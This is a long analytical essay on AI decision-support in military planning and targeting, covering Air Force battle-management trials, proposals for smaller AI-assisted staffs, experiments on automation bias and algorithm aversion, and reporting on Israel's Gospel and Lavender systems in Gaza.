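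The unfamiliar scenarios can support the case for the tools, but the tools may help most in situations where users are least able to check their output. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger, a battle manager in DASH 2, said he automatically thought of the surveillance aircraft he knew, when a satellite might do the job without putting a crew at risk. Software could suggest the satellite. But Mucheberger also said he lacked the training to make full use of other services' systems, and someone without that training would struggle to notice if a plan had the satellite passing overhead at the wrong time.

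The measured speed gain is smaller when the timing includes the person using the software. In DASH 1, the average decision by people and software together was seven times faster. In DASH 2, software alone was 120 times faster by Claude's figures, counting a whole batch of plans. The same pattern appeared in May 2026, when the Air Force linked several tools for the first time. Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager, said that his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task and could now finish five or six in that time, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*. That is about ten minutes per task. The software answers in seconds, so most of that time presumably goes to reading, checking and deciding. Sochia's estimate is probably a better guide to what a headquarters would gain than the figure of 400.

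Trust grew during the trials. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen began DASH 3 as a sceptic but came to see the output as a good foundation, "about 80% solutions" that people could improve. Ohlund's team observed no hallucinations (invented output). These signs are encouraging, but the published results don't report how often operators approved a flawed plan from the software, which is needed to judge over-reliance.

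### Checking thirty plans

Suppose an officer receives 30 plans from a tool as good as the best in DASH 3. Each plan has a 97 per cent chance of being viable, and we assume for now that errors are independent. The chance that all 30 are viable is 0.97^30, or about 40 per cent, so there is about a 60 per cent chance that at least one is flawed.

If the officer picks one plan at random, the chance that it is flawed is 3 per cent, far lower than for the human planners in DASH 3. The 60 per cent chance that at least one plan is flawed matters when she has to vouch for the whole set, either because the force will carry out all 30 against different targets or because a general will choose among them. The risk that a flawed plan gets through then depends on how many flaws she catches.

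| Share of flawed plans she catches | Chance that at least one flaw remains among the 30 |
|---|---|
| **None** | 60% |
| **Half** | 36% |
| **80%** | 17% |
| **95%** | 4% |

The software wrote the 30 plans in less than a minute, but checking them at two minutes each takes an hour. The reviewer will see about 32 good plans for every bad one, and two batches in five contain no bad plans, so there is little reason to stay alert. A reviewer who needs only one workable plan can check the top one, stop if it is sound, and keep nearly all the time the software saved.

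That shortcut relies on the ranking, which a flaw can distort. A plan that ignores cloud can use the nearest aircraft, so it looks faster than one that allows for cloud. If flaws always made plans look better, the top-ranked plan would be flawed in 60 per cent of batches, even though 97 per cent of all plans were sound. Flaws will not always improve a plan's ranking, but an officer still has good reason to check the top-ranked plan most carefully.

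Errors may also share a cause. If the weather feed fails, all 30 plans could be wrong for the same reason. In the extreme case, 97 batches in 100 would have no errors, and every plan in the other three would be wrong. The chance that a batch contains any flaw would fall from 60 per cent to 3, but comparing the plans would no longer help, because they would agree. She would do better to spend her hour checking the data that all the plans rely on. If the errors are independent, she needs to look at every plan, but she will rarely know in advance which kind she has.

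Linking tools together also multiplies errors. The May 2026 trial used one tool to identify objects and events, another to match them with available forces, and a third to write courses of action. If each were right 97 per cent of the time and nobody corrected errors between them, about 91 per cent of the final plans would be sound. Writing courses of action is only one of the 13 steps the Air Force lists for producing a plan that forces can carry out. With the same accuracy and no corrections across 13 steps, the figure would fall to about 67 per cent. Having a person check the work between steps would raise it but slow the process.

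Ohlund said that a battle manager has no authority to order an action in space or cyberspace, but prepares the options for a general who does. He wants computers to do that preparation. The general would keep the same formal authority but would increasingly choose among options produced by software.

The Air Force has since made its test problems more ambiguous and tested what happens when the rules of engagement change partway through. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes a trial of this kind in July 2026 in which a Space Force officer led the crew. It includes favourable comments from officers and researchers but no error rates, so it does not show whether the tools still have an advantage on problems without a clear best answer.

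### Does AI make the large staff obsolete?

In *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, Benjamin Jensen of CSIS and Matthew Strohmeyer of the company Scale AI argue that if a few people with software can write more plans than a large staff, an armed force might not need the large staff. They consider the modern staff, a system inherited from Napoleon's time, too slow for current warfare. They want smaller staffs supported by AI agents, programs that pursue a goal through several steps without a new instruction for each.

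In Defense One's *AI is about to reshape command structures that haven’t changed much* (2025), Jensen summarises an argument against large headquarters. Headquarters have added people to deal with air, space and information warfare, and each addition requires more coordination and brings less benefit. Jensen calls this habit of adding people to solve harder problems the "Napoleonic staff trap". A large central headquarters is also vulnerable to the cyber attacks, jamming and long-range missiles that China could use against it. This vulnerability would exist even if AI were no better at planning than people, though jamming could also cut a small staff off from its software.

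Jensen and Strohmeyer compared three designs, Networked, Relational and Adaptive, and judged the Adaptive one the most effective and resilient. All three keep human experts to manage the software, verify its recommendations and take over if networks fail. Officers would also need to learn how AI agents work and how to build them. The Pentagon's AI office funded the research, and Strohmeyer's employer sells AI to the armed forces. Those interests are a reason to check the argument against evidence from other sources.

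*AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026), from the US Army War College, describes a wargame on 18 July 2025 in a course for staff officers. One team had Donovan, Scale AI's system, running the language model GPT-4o. Instructors discouraged its use at the start, and as soon as they allowed it, the team asked it for a solution. Its plan looked sound but did not account for limits on resources, and the players took half an hour to realise that it could not work. One of them still defended it, saying, "The machine said it was okay." The team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

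Psychologists call this anchoring, in which the first answer people see pulls their later thinking towards it. The team did not simply accept bad advice, since it found the flaw, but by then it had spent 30 minutes developing the plan. Without the AI, someone would have had to invent a plan and might have tested it sooner. Human staffs also anchor on a forceful colonel's first idea. Wilcox and Metcalf do not report how often teams without software lose half an hour in the same way, so the game shows that the problem can occur, but not that AI makes it more common.

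Their other example is weaker. On 1 July 2025, student strategists had to propose an American response to a Chinese cyber attack. None of their proposals mentioned Taiwan, and neither did the AI's output. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that language models cannot reason about unprecedented problems because they rely on patterns in past data. But Taiwan is among the most discussed subjects in Chinese-American relations, so there was plenty of precedent, and the students missed it too. The exercise is better evidence that a group and its software can both miss the same issue. Much stronger models have also overtaken GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, so it is a poor basis for claims about what AI can never do. The same caution applies to earlier War College experiments in which language models proved unreliable at calculation, geography and remembering long discussions.

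Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal. It is still relevant to the proposal for smaller staffs, because it was the people who anchored, and a more capable model might not prevent that.

Both sides want people to verify what the software produces, but they disagree about whether the technology is ready for armed forces to reorganise around it. The trials so far do not settle that. DASH tested particular tasks within battle management, using tools that were not ready for operational use, and Scarlet Dragon tested targeting. A staff also does work outside those tasks, such as negotiating with allies, noticing that a subordinate unit is exhausted and telling the commander that a favourite idea will fail. Cutting the staff could remove the specialist who knows that an infrared sensor is useless in cloud, and nobody would notice the loss until a plan depended on that knowledge.

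A fair trial would give the same campaign to a traditional staff, a traditional staff with AI and a small staff with AI. The organisers would plant errors in the software's output, cut the network partway through, and have judges score the plans without knowing who wrote them. War on the Rocks has published an argument for using AI agents in exercises while rethinking how staffs are organised. Those exercises could include this comparison at little extra cost.

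Wilcox and Metcalf advise planners to think about a problem before they put it to the AI, to use training to see models fail, and to stop using the software whenever they no longer understand their own plan. Thinking first should reduce anchoring, but it uses some of the time the software saves. A staff with a week to plan a campaign can spare an hour for this. Battle managers in DASH 3 took about 19 minutes to write a course of action, and having to do that before asking the software would remove most of its speed advantage.

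## What experiments and surveys show about trust in machine advice

Experimenters decide in advance which advice will be wrong, so they can count how often people accept it. The Air Force trials lack this figure. Several research teams have now measured it, some of them with cadets and trainee officers, though the tasks were much simpler than those a headquarters faces.

### How often people follow wrong advice

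Kahn and colleagues ran the most direct test of automation bias in a military group in May 2025, at the US Military Academy at West Point. They emailed 529 cadets in a compulsory international relations course, and 236 completed the survey in return for a tiny bonus on their course marks. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 civilians from an earlier survey in nine countries, all aged 25 or under with some university education.

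Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile by the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they each saw ten partly hidden aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to identify each one. In most rounds, a supposed teammate then gave advice, which was right or wrong at random, and the participant could keep or change their answer. The survey described the teammate as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained or still in training.

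The main results cover AI advice in the five easier rounds, where a careful person could check the aircraft against a guide. Cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 per cent of these trials and civilians in 9.0 per cent, but these shares include trials in which the advice was right and could not have misled anyone. The paper's regression model, which covers only the trials with wrong advice and adjusts for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, gives rates of 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians.

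| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| **Easier trials with AI advice** | 516 | 1,592 |
| **Trials where the person switched to a wrong answer** | 20 | 143 |
| **Share of all these trials** | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| **Estimated share of trials with wrong advice** | 8.3% (range 4.4–12.1%) | 18.2% (range 15.0–21.3%) |
| **Trials classed as rejecting right advice** | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

The higher figures are the better guide to over-reliance, because they show how often wrong advice succeeded when people received it.

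The last row of the table seems to count people as rejecting right advice when their first answer already agreed with it and they had nothing to change. Otherwise, because only about half of the trials had right advice, cadets would have rejected it in 229 of roughly 260 cases, or nearly nine in ten, and civilians would have done the same, which is implausible. Kahn and colleagues treat the row as algorithm aversion and conclude that people discount good advice more readily than they accept bad advice. If the count does include people who already agreed, the experiment provides little evidence about algorithm aversion.

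Even the 8.3 per cent leaves out some errors that would matter to a headquarters, because when a person makes the same mistake as the software, the wrong label goes through without anyone changing their mind. Cadets got 77 per cent of their practice answers right. If they did about as well in the easier rounds, they agreed with wrong advice from the start in about 23 per cent of cases and switched to it in another 8 per cent, so nearly a third of the wrong advice would have gone through. Most of those errors would have happened without the software too, but having a person check the software's advice would not have stopped them.

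The experiment could not measure errors of omission. Experimenters could measure those by having software mark all but a few of the launchers in a set of images, then counting how many of the unmarked ones people find.

### Skill, training and a little knowledge

The cadets may have done better because West Point teaches them about AI and about decisions with serious consequences. Kahn and colleagues favour this explanation but say they cannot prove it. The groups also differed in other ways. The cadets all attended one academy, and 72 per cent of them were men, compared with 43 per cent of the civilians.

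They also differed in skill. Civilians got 52 per cent of practice answers right, and guessing would have given 50. Someone who cannot do a task loses little by taking advice, so some of the civilians' switching may have been reasonable. A difference remained after the regression controlled for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill.

The civilians were also surveyed in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had made AI's abilities and mistakes familiar. Kahn and colleagues reply that identifying an aircraft does not depend on knowledge of technology, and that the average person's understanding of AI has probably changed little. Attitudes may have changed more. Civilians who thought AI more accurate than people outnumbered those who disagreed by 27 percentage points, while among the cadets those who disagreed were ahead by 7 points. Civilians surveyed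 in 2025 might have been more sceptical too.

Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for a teammate described as extensively tested as for one described as still in training, while the description made almost no difference to civilians. Neither group responded very differently to AI and human advice. The paper presents the cadets' response to testing as well-calibrated trust. However, the advice was right or wrong at random, so the "tested" teammate was no more accurate than the other. The cadets were sensible to value testing, but they were relying on a claim they could not check. A supplier's claims about its software could influence a staff in the same way.

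The experiment's design comes from *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), published in a journal in 2024. Horowitz and Kahn surveyed about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. The 702 civilians are part of this sample. The researchers scored each person's AI background by combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. People with the least background had a 20 per cent chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The chance rose to 25 per cent for those with a moderate background, then fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding of it.

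The pattern suggests that a little knowledge of AI can increase over-reliance, but the evidence is indirect. Horowitz and Kahn counted every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so the peak shows the level of AI knowledge at which people were most willing to listen to the AI, which sometimes helped them. Very few people knew much about AI, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions fully correctly. In the later comparison with cadets, background in AI had no significant effect on whether people followed wrong advice.

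The eight-hour Maven course that the US Army was developing could make soldiers comfortable with the software before they learn where it fails. The Army could check this by testing whether soldiers catch the same planted errors before and after the course.

The evidence on skill is more consistent. In the survey of 9,000 people, those who got every practice answer wrong changed their answers after AI advice more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those with perfect scores. If AI tools let people do analysts' work without the training, they may be the users most likely to accept the software's mistakes.

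### When soldiers distrust or ignore the machine

Experiments closer to real targeting have found people wary of software. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in July in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, for which the researchers built a close replica of a decision-support system used in targeting. They found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage, according to the abstract reproduced in *AI for Military Support* (2026) on the security blog Schneier on Security. Participants were less averse, and assessed recommendations more thoughtfully, when the recommendations came with explanations.

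In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Yahli Shereshevsky (2026), a law lecturer at the University of Haifa, describes what appears to be the same research, which he conducted with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. He writes that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software, but that more detailed information removed the gap. He reports no evidence of automation bias but warns that this is a single study with clear limits. Neither the abstract nor his essay gives the size of the gap.

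*The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, a University of Haifa project page, describes three researchers' plan to have military personnel assess intelligence on a target from either AI or human analysts. This kind of test shows which source people prefer, but not whether they rely on either source more than its accuracy warrants. Suppose officers approve 80 per cent of the targets that human analysts propose and 70 per cent of those that software proposes, but only 60 per cent of the targets in each group are valid. The officers prefer human advice, but they still approve too many of the software's targets.

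For the same reason, it is hard to say whether the explanations helped. They were useful if they led officers to approve more sound recommendations, but harmful if they made unsound ones equally persuasive. Experimenters could find out by attaching equally detailed reasons to right and wrong recommendations and comparing how much approval rises for each.

People can also be wary of a software's advice only if they know that it came from software. In a headquarters, an analyst may confirm the software's label, a targeteer may write it into a brief, and the commander may then read the brief as a colleague's work. Only the analyst would then know to distrust the software. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency marks some products as "machine-generated", which could help people further up the chain stay cautious.

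The Israeli results fit poorly with press reports that officers in Gaza approved targets in as little as 20 seconds, though people may take more care when researchers are watching.

Officers' reluctance to approve individual strikes may not reduce the total number of strikes. Shereshevsky compares a human-led process that finds 100 legitimate targets a year with an AI system that could generate 50 a day. Officers who rejected half of the system's proposals would still approve more than 9,000 a year. He and Yuval Shany argue that armed forces have shown restraint partly because they could not find and attack every lawful target, and that software may remove this limit. Shereshevsky presents this as a theoretical argument that his experiment did not test.

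An Australian experiment found no sign that trainee officers used AI output when deciding whether to shoot. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested 81 trainees in 2024 (*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*). Each trainee played a gunner protecting colleagues on a reconnaissance mission and watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds. In every clip a stranger appeared, holding either a weapon or something harmless, such as a camera or phone, and the trainee could click a mouse to shoot. Some clips carried boxes and labels like those of computer vision software, and some of the labels were wrong.

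The labels had no statistically significant effect on the trainees' decisions, whether the labels were right or wrong. Dobos and colleagues suggest that the trainees relied on what they saw themselves, partly because the instructions had warned them that labels could be wrong.

Trainees often misjudged what they saw. If the published results are treated as a standard logit model, which converts such estimates into probabilities, they imply that trainees watching the clearer version of the video decided correctly about 93 per cent of the time when the stranger in the first set of clips held a rifle, but only about 29 per cent of the time when the stranger held a camera. In the camera clips, trainees therefore shot someone who posed no threat about seven times in ten. Correct labels from the software could have prevented many of these mistakes if trainees had used them. With only 81 participants,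 however, the experiment could have missed a modest effect of the labels.

### What officers say they would trust

Surveys of attitudes can reach senior officers, who seldom take part in experiments. Lushenko (2026, *AI, trust, and the war room*) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, he reports nearly 100 usable responses and more than 800 separate ratings. The officers were those he could reach (a convenience sample) and do not represent the armed forces as a whole.

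He used a conjoint survey, which asks people to rate versions of an imaginary system whose features vary at random. Because the features vary independently, comparing average ratings shows how much each one matters. The officers imagined a large war in which the US Army used a new AI technology against an equally strong enemy. Each officer rated nine versions of the technology from 1 (strong distrust) to 5 (strong trust). The versions differed in nine features, including the system's purpose and precision, the degree of human control, the civilian deaths and the soldiers saved.

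Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, on which 0.5 is neutral. Civilian deaths affected trust the most. The highest toll lowered trust by 0.31 compared with the lowest, or about one and a quarter points on the original scale.

| Feature | Compared with | Change in trust |
|---|---|---|
| **Highest civilian deaths** | Lowest civilian deaths | −0.31 |
| **Maximum precision** | Moderate precision | +0.11 |
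| **International regulation** | No regulation | +0.09 |
| **Full autonomy** | Control shared with people | −0.09 |
| **Use for intelligence collection** | Use for strikes | +0.07 |
| **High contribution to the mission** | Medium contribution | +0.05 |

Officers also trusted manually operated systems less than those that shared control between people and software. Their trust did not clearly depend on whether the system worked on land, in the air or in space, or on whether China or Russia had adopted it.

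Most of the officers' average ratings were above neutral, although Lushenko takes the results as a sign that officers remain sceptical of AI. Trust averaged 0.59 even for fully autonomous systems, and fell below neutral, to 0.47, for those that caused the most civilian deaths. The officers seem willing to trust AI on certain conditions.

In November 2023 he gave the survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains university students to become officers. They were more trusting than the senior officers, even of less accurate systems, particularly when a system contributed most to the mission. This result may be compatible with the caution of the West Point cadets, because the students were rating imaginary systems while the West Point cadets were deciding whether to accept particular advice.

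A trust rating records an attitude, and people may behave differently when they use a system. The officers surveyed had no images to check or wrong recommendations to catch. An officer who gave a system a 2 might still follow it late at night when a general wants an answer, while one who gave it a 5 might check every output. Lushenko acknowledges that the survey did not reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep of a crisis, and that people may express trust because their leaders expect it. The survey also told officers how many civilians had died, which nobody can know when approving a strike.

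### Deciding against the clock

The aircraft experiments used harder images with the shorter time limit, so they cannot isolate the effect of time. Some of the clearest evidence on that effect comes from medicine.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task with AI advice two weeks later, with a time limit on half of the images in each session. The AI generally improved the estimates and offset some of the harm from the time limit. But in about 7 per cent of cases, wrong advice overturned an assessment that had been right. This was no more common under time pressure, but the resulting estimates were then further from the truth.

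Researchers can measure how far people move towards advice with a number called the weight of advice:

ω = (F − I) / (A − I)

Reliance on advice can be measured as ω = (F − I) / (A − I), where I is the person's initial estimate, A is the advice and F is the final estimate. If an analyst first counts 40 lorries, the software reports 60 and she settles on 50, ω is (50 − 40) / (60 − 40), or 0.5. It would be 0 if she ignored the advice and 1 if she adopted it completely. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), which appears to use the same pathology experiment, reports average reliance, on a similar scale, of 0.49 without a time limit and 0.55 with one.

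A small rise like this in the weight people give the software may be sensible, because their own estimates get worse when they hurry and the software's do not. But it also makes the outcome worse when the software is wrong, which fits the larger errors that Rosbach and colleagues found. They note that one earlier study found people relied on automation more when time was short, while another found they relied on it less.

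*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) separates useful reliance from harmful reliance by measuring how often people who start with a wrong answer switch to correct advice, and how often people who start with a correct answer resist wrong advice. Time pressure lowered both rates, along with overall accuracy. People in a hurry therefore became worse at telling good advice from bad, which is a different problem from trusting the machine too much.

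The same experiment put some participants under pressure by threatening them with a loss of money. They spent 40 per cent longer on their first decision and 10 per cent longer considering the advice, but they used the advice less appropriately and were less accurate. A superior who demands good results might have the same effect, though the threat of losing money is only a rough approximation of pressure from a superior. A captain may hesitate to contradict software that the general has praised, even if she has time to check it. Experimenters could test this by telling half of a group of officers that their commander relies on the system, then giving both halves the same wrong advice.

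Workload may matter separately from time limits. Rosbach and colleagues note that most research links automation bias to doing several tasks at once, but that it also occurs when people have only one task. This may be partly because the advice is hard to verify. Even with an hour to spare, an officer cannot check a building's label if the only image of the building is the one the software misread.

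In the pathology experiment, experts with more professional experience relied less on the AI, as did those who were more confident in their unaided estimates. But experts who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more, so an officer's confidence in a plan she made with software is poor evidence that she has checked it.

### Why a run of right answers weakens checking

Lyell and Coiera's finding that consistent accuracy increases automation bias makes sense partly because checking a reliable system seldom turns anything up.

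Suppose an officer starts with no idea how often a new system is wrong and checks every output. Under a standard rule of probability, after n right answers in a row she should put the chance that the next one is wrong at 1/(n + 2). That is 10 per cent after eight right answers and 1 per cent after 98. If each check takes two minutes, she can expect to spend 20 minutes finding an error in the first case and 200 minutes in the second, so she has good reason to check less when other work is waiting.

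This reasoning holds only while conditions stay the same. If the weather changes, the enemy starts using decoys or the supplier replaces the model, 98 right answers under the old conditions are much weaker evidence that the next one will be right. The map on her screen may look the same after such a change. Once she stops checking, she stops finding errors, so the system's record continues to look perfect however often it fails.

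Short experiments are unlikely to produce this kind of complacency. In the aircraft experiment, the advice was wrong about half the time over ten rounds, so participants never saw a long run of correct advice that might have made them relax. A better test would give officers several hundred correct outputs over a few days, then introduce errors without warning.

### Training, explanations and independent checks

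One possible remedy for over-reliance is to have people reach their own answer before they see the machine's. Wilcox and Metcalf gave planners similar advice after their wargame. In Kahn and colleagues' experiment, everyone identified the aircraft before receiving any advice. Over-reliance may therefore be more common in a headquarters than in the experiment, because the software's box is often already on the image when the analyst opens it. The experiment did not measure how much answering first helped, because no comparison group saw the advice and the aircraft together.

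A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that the most effective designs for reducing automation bias encourage people to question the output and check it independently. Explanations that are too simple or take too much mental effort can make misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who know little about AI.

This is compatible with the Israeli result that explanations reduced aversion. In both cases, explanations may simply have made people more willing to accept what the software produced. That helps when staff reject too much good advice but does harm when they already accept too much bad advice, so an armed force needs to know which mistake its people are making before it adds explanations.

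Warnings may lead people to ignore correct advice. This may have happened with the Australian trainees, who knew that labels could be wrong. It would be more useful to tell people when the software fails, for instance that it often confuses cameras with rifles in poor light. They would then have a reason to check those cases closely and rely on the software more in others.

The evidence for training is promising but indirect. The West Point cadets had more education in AI than the civilians and made fewer errors, but people were not randomly assigned to that education. The Army could run a proper trial at little cost as it introduces its Maven course. Half of the classes, chosen at random, would spend an extra hour looking for planted mistakes, and all the soldiers would take the same test some months later.

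### From single choices to a busy headquarters

People who do a task for a living may be harder to mislead than survey participants. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) identified nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited online workers, who had no stake in the task and an incentive to finish quickly. The evidence of bias was much weaker when experts did work that resembled their own jobs, as they did in all four studies that found none. The West Point experiment falls between these two groups, because its task was military but cadets faced no consequences for misidentifying an aircraft.

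Professionals in a headquarters have far more reason to take care, but they also work in conditions that make checking harder.

| | In the experiments | In a busy headquarters | Likely effect in the headquarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Consequences of a mistake** | Few or none | People may die | More careful checking |
| **Order of work** | People often answer before seeing advice | The software's output often comes first | More over-reliance |
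| **How often advice is wrong** | About half the time in the aircraft experiments | Rarely, if the software is good | Less checking |
| **Number of decisions** | 10 to 20 | Possibly hundreds in a shift | More over-reliance as people tire |
| **Evidence to check against** | Usually in the image itself | Spread across several systems, or missing | More errors that nobody can catch |
| **Other people** | The participant decides alone | Analysts, lawyers and commanders share the work | Depends on whether each makes a separate check |

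The last difference could matter as much as any of the others. Suppose an analyst, a targeteer and a commander would each miss one wrong label in ten. About one wrong label in 1,000 gets past them if all three check independently, but one in ten does if the targeteer and the commander both assume that the analyst has checked. An experiment on individuals cannot show which case is closer to what happens in practice.

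Kahn and colleagues suggest that future laboratory experiments use teams to test whether a procedure that tells people to trust an algorithm too much leads to bad results. In the same experiments, researchers could plant an error and track it from the analyst's screen to the commander's brief, recording who saw it, what each person could have checked and who approved it.

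## What wartime records show about who decided

The evidence from wars consists of soldiers' accounts, leaked orders, official strike counts and outside groups' records of the dead, because researchers cannot plant an error in a real war and follow it up the chain of command. To use this evidence, a reader has to separate what the software proposed, who had formal authority to approve a strike, and how closely anyone checked the proposal.

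### Gospel and Lavender

Israel's war in Gaza, which followed the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, has the fullest record. Israeli intelligence used one system, Gospel, to propose places to attack and another, Lavender, to list people. The most detailed description of both is *Israel Built An ‘AI Factory’ For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza* (Dwoskin, 2024), a Washington Post investigation that the NZ Herald republished. It draws on documents and on interviews with more than a dozen people who knew the systems.

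Gospel uses hundreds of algorithms to search a central store of military intelligence, and produces the coordinates of tunnels, rockets and other sites. One algorithm searched thousands of satellite photographs for a fabric that Hamas used to hide the digging over a buried rocket. A former officer said that the tools did a week's work in 30 minutes. If an analyst accepts a recommended target, a senior officer adds it to the target bank, a list of targets ready for attack.

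According to three of Dwoskin's sources, Lavender scores each person on how likely they are to belong to Hamas or Islamic Jihad. Frequently changing phones and addresses can raise the score, and so can sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant. Abraham (2024) first described the system in *‘Lavender’*, published in the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972. When Democracy Now! interviewed him, it put the number of people on the list at up to 37,000.

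The military approved extensive use of Lavender after intelligence staff checked a random sample and found 90 per cent of it correct, Ynetnews reports. At that rate, a list of 37,000 people would include 3,700 mistakes. The 90 per cent figure applies only to lists made in the same way as the sample. Someone has to set the score at which a person becomes a suspect, and lowering it would add names and probably raise the share of mistakes.

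The IDF (Israel Defense Forces) told the Guardian that it does not use AI to identify terrorists or to predict whether someone is one. It called Lavender "simply a database" for comparing intelligence sources. The New York Times investigation *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024) also describes Lavender as a database of suspected militants' phone numbers and addresses. The accounts would be easier to reconcile if other software calculated the scores and Lavender only stored them, but the military's denial that it uses AI to predict who is a terrorist would still contradict Dwoskin's sources. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) observes that the military does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

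The accounts largely agree that people held formal authority over strikes, but they differ on how much those people checked. An Israeli intelligence official told Dwoskin that an officer has to sign off on every recommendation, and even the most critical accounts describe people approving strikes.

### Twenty seconds or five hours

In the best-known claim, one of Abraham's sources said that staff often served only as a "rubber stamp", and that they personally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing (excerpted in Longreads, 2024). They used this time to check that the target was male. The check might reveal that Lavender had marked a woman by mistake, but it could not show that a man had only a loose connection to a militant group.

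| Account | How people checked a proposed target |
|---|---|
| **Abraham's source** | For about 20 seconds, to confirm that the target was male |
| **Dwoskin's sources** | For between three minutes and five hours; in some cases, without any corroboration |
| **Kingsley's sources** | Some units waited to hear the person talk about their role in Hamas's military wing; others accepted a listing in Lavender |
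| **Israeli military** | Analysts had to examine each target independently; superiors would have overruled anyone who relied only on Lavender |

Kahn and colleagues, citing Dwoskin's investigation, conclude that the early reports of decisions in seconds were "likely incorrect". They argue that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels commanders accepted under Israel's rules of engagement. Dwoskin's range of three minutes to five hours is evidence against the idea that 20 seconds was normal everywhere.

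Dwoskin's article disputes how common the 20-second check was, but its other findings support the original story's claim that some people checked very little. Before the war, analysts needed two pieces of intelligence from human sources to confirm a Lavender prediction. Two people said that the military cut this to one when the war began. An intelligence officer said that some poorly trained soldiers in the Gaza division attacked people without corroborating the predictions at all, and another person said that at times the only check was that the target was male.

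The two times may also describe different steps. Dwoskin's figures are for analysts vetting a proposal, while Abraham's source described the moment before authorising a strike. A 20-second approval could be reasonable if an analyst had already spent three hours on the target, but without that earlier review it was the only scrutiny the target received.

At least eight officers told Kingsley that the amount of verification varied from unit to unit. Three said that some units treated a listing in Lavender as enough to confirm that someone was a militant. The military denies that this was its policy. Both statements could be true, since a unit can ignore a policy, especially when its superiors want more targets. Five officers told the Times that the military encouraged many of them to propose a certain number of targets each day. The experiments in which Israeli personnel were wary of software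 did not include this pressure.

We can't tell from the pace of the bombing how long each check took. On 2 November 2023 the military announced that Gospel had helped it bomb 12,000 targets, or about 450 a day since the war began. Dwoskin reports that about 300 soldiers staffed the target centre around the clock. If each worked an eight-hour shift, they had 2,400 working hours a day, or more than five per target bombed. The true figure may be lower, because they also had to deal with proposals that nobody approved and probably had other duties. But the centre had enough people for longer checks, so any 20-second approvals probably resulted from procedure, or from too few people having authority to approve, rather than from a shortage of analysts.

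### The order of 7 October

The clearest evidence on formal authority is a series of military orders that Kingsley and other Times reporters reviewed and confirmed with officers. The reporters also interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, including more than 25 who had helped vet, approve or strike targets.

| Date | Rule |
|---|---|
| **Earlier wars in Gaza** | Many strikes only if officers expected no civilian deaths; sometimes up to five, rarely ten or more |
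| **7 October 2023, 1 p.m.** | Mid-ranking officers may risk up to 20 civilians in each strike, including strikes on the lowest-ranking fighters |
| **8 October** | All strikes together may endanger up to 500 civilians a day |
| **10 October** | The military removes the daily limit |
| **5 November** | Officers need special permission to endanger more than ten civilians when striking low-ranking militants who pose no imminent threat |
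| **Late January 2024** | Nearly all strikes this deadly need special permission, except those on the most senior Hamas commanders |

Authority over these strikes therefore moved down the chain of command in a single day and partly back up over the next four months. Strikes close to sites like schools and clinics still needed approval from senior commanders, who regularly gave it. Strikes that endangered more than 100 civilians needed approval from senior generals or, in some cases, political leaders.

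The timing suggests that orders, not software, shifted formal authority. The military issued the first order within hours of the attack, while it still had a bank of targets that people had vetted before the war. Israel also had the software earlier. Dwoskin reports that Israel used data science to hit 450 targets in an 11-day war in 2021, when, according to the Times, mid-ranking officers had far less freedom. The rules tightened after November 2023, although the software was still available.

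Two Israeli attempts to kill Shaldan al-Najjar, a senior commander in Islamic Jihad, show what the change in rules could do. In 2014, officers telephoned his neighbours and dropped a small warning projectile on the roof, and everyone escaped. On 10 October 2023, after an order had made such warnings optional, an aircraft bombed the house he was visiting, with no warning. The strike killed him and 20 members of his extended family, according to his brother. Israel had known who he was since at least 2014, so it did not need Lavender to identify him.

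Software affected how often officers used their new authority. The air force went through much of the pre-war target bank within days, according to 11 officers and officials. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, said that analysts used to produce 50 new targets in Gaza a year and that the new system produced 100 a day. Permission to strike thousands of low-ranking fighters would have been much less useful without a quick way to find them. Some people familiar with the military's practices told Dwoskin that automation had made it easier to accept more civilian casualties because it could supply so many minor targets.

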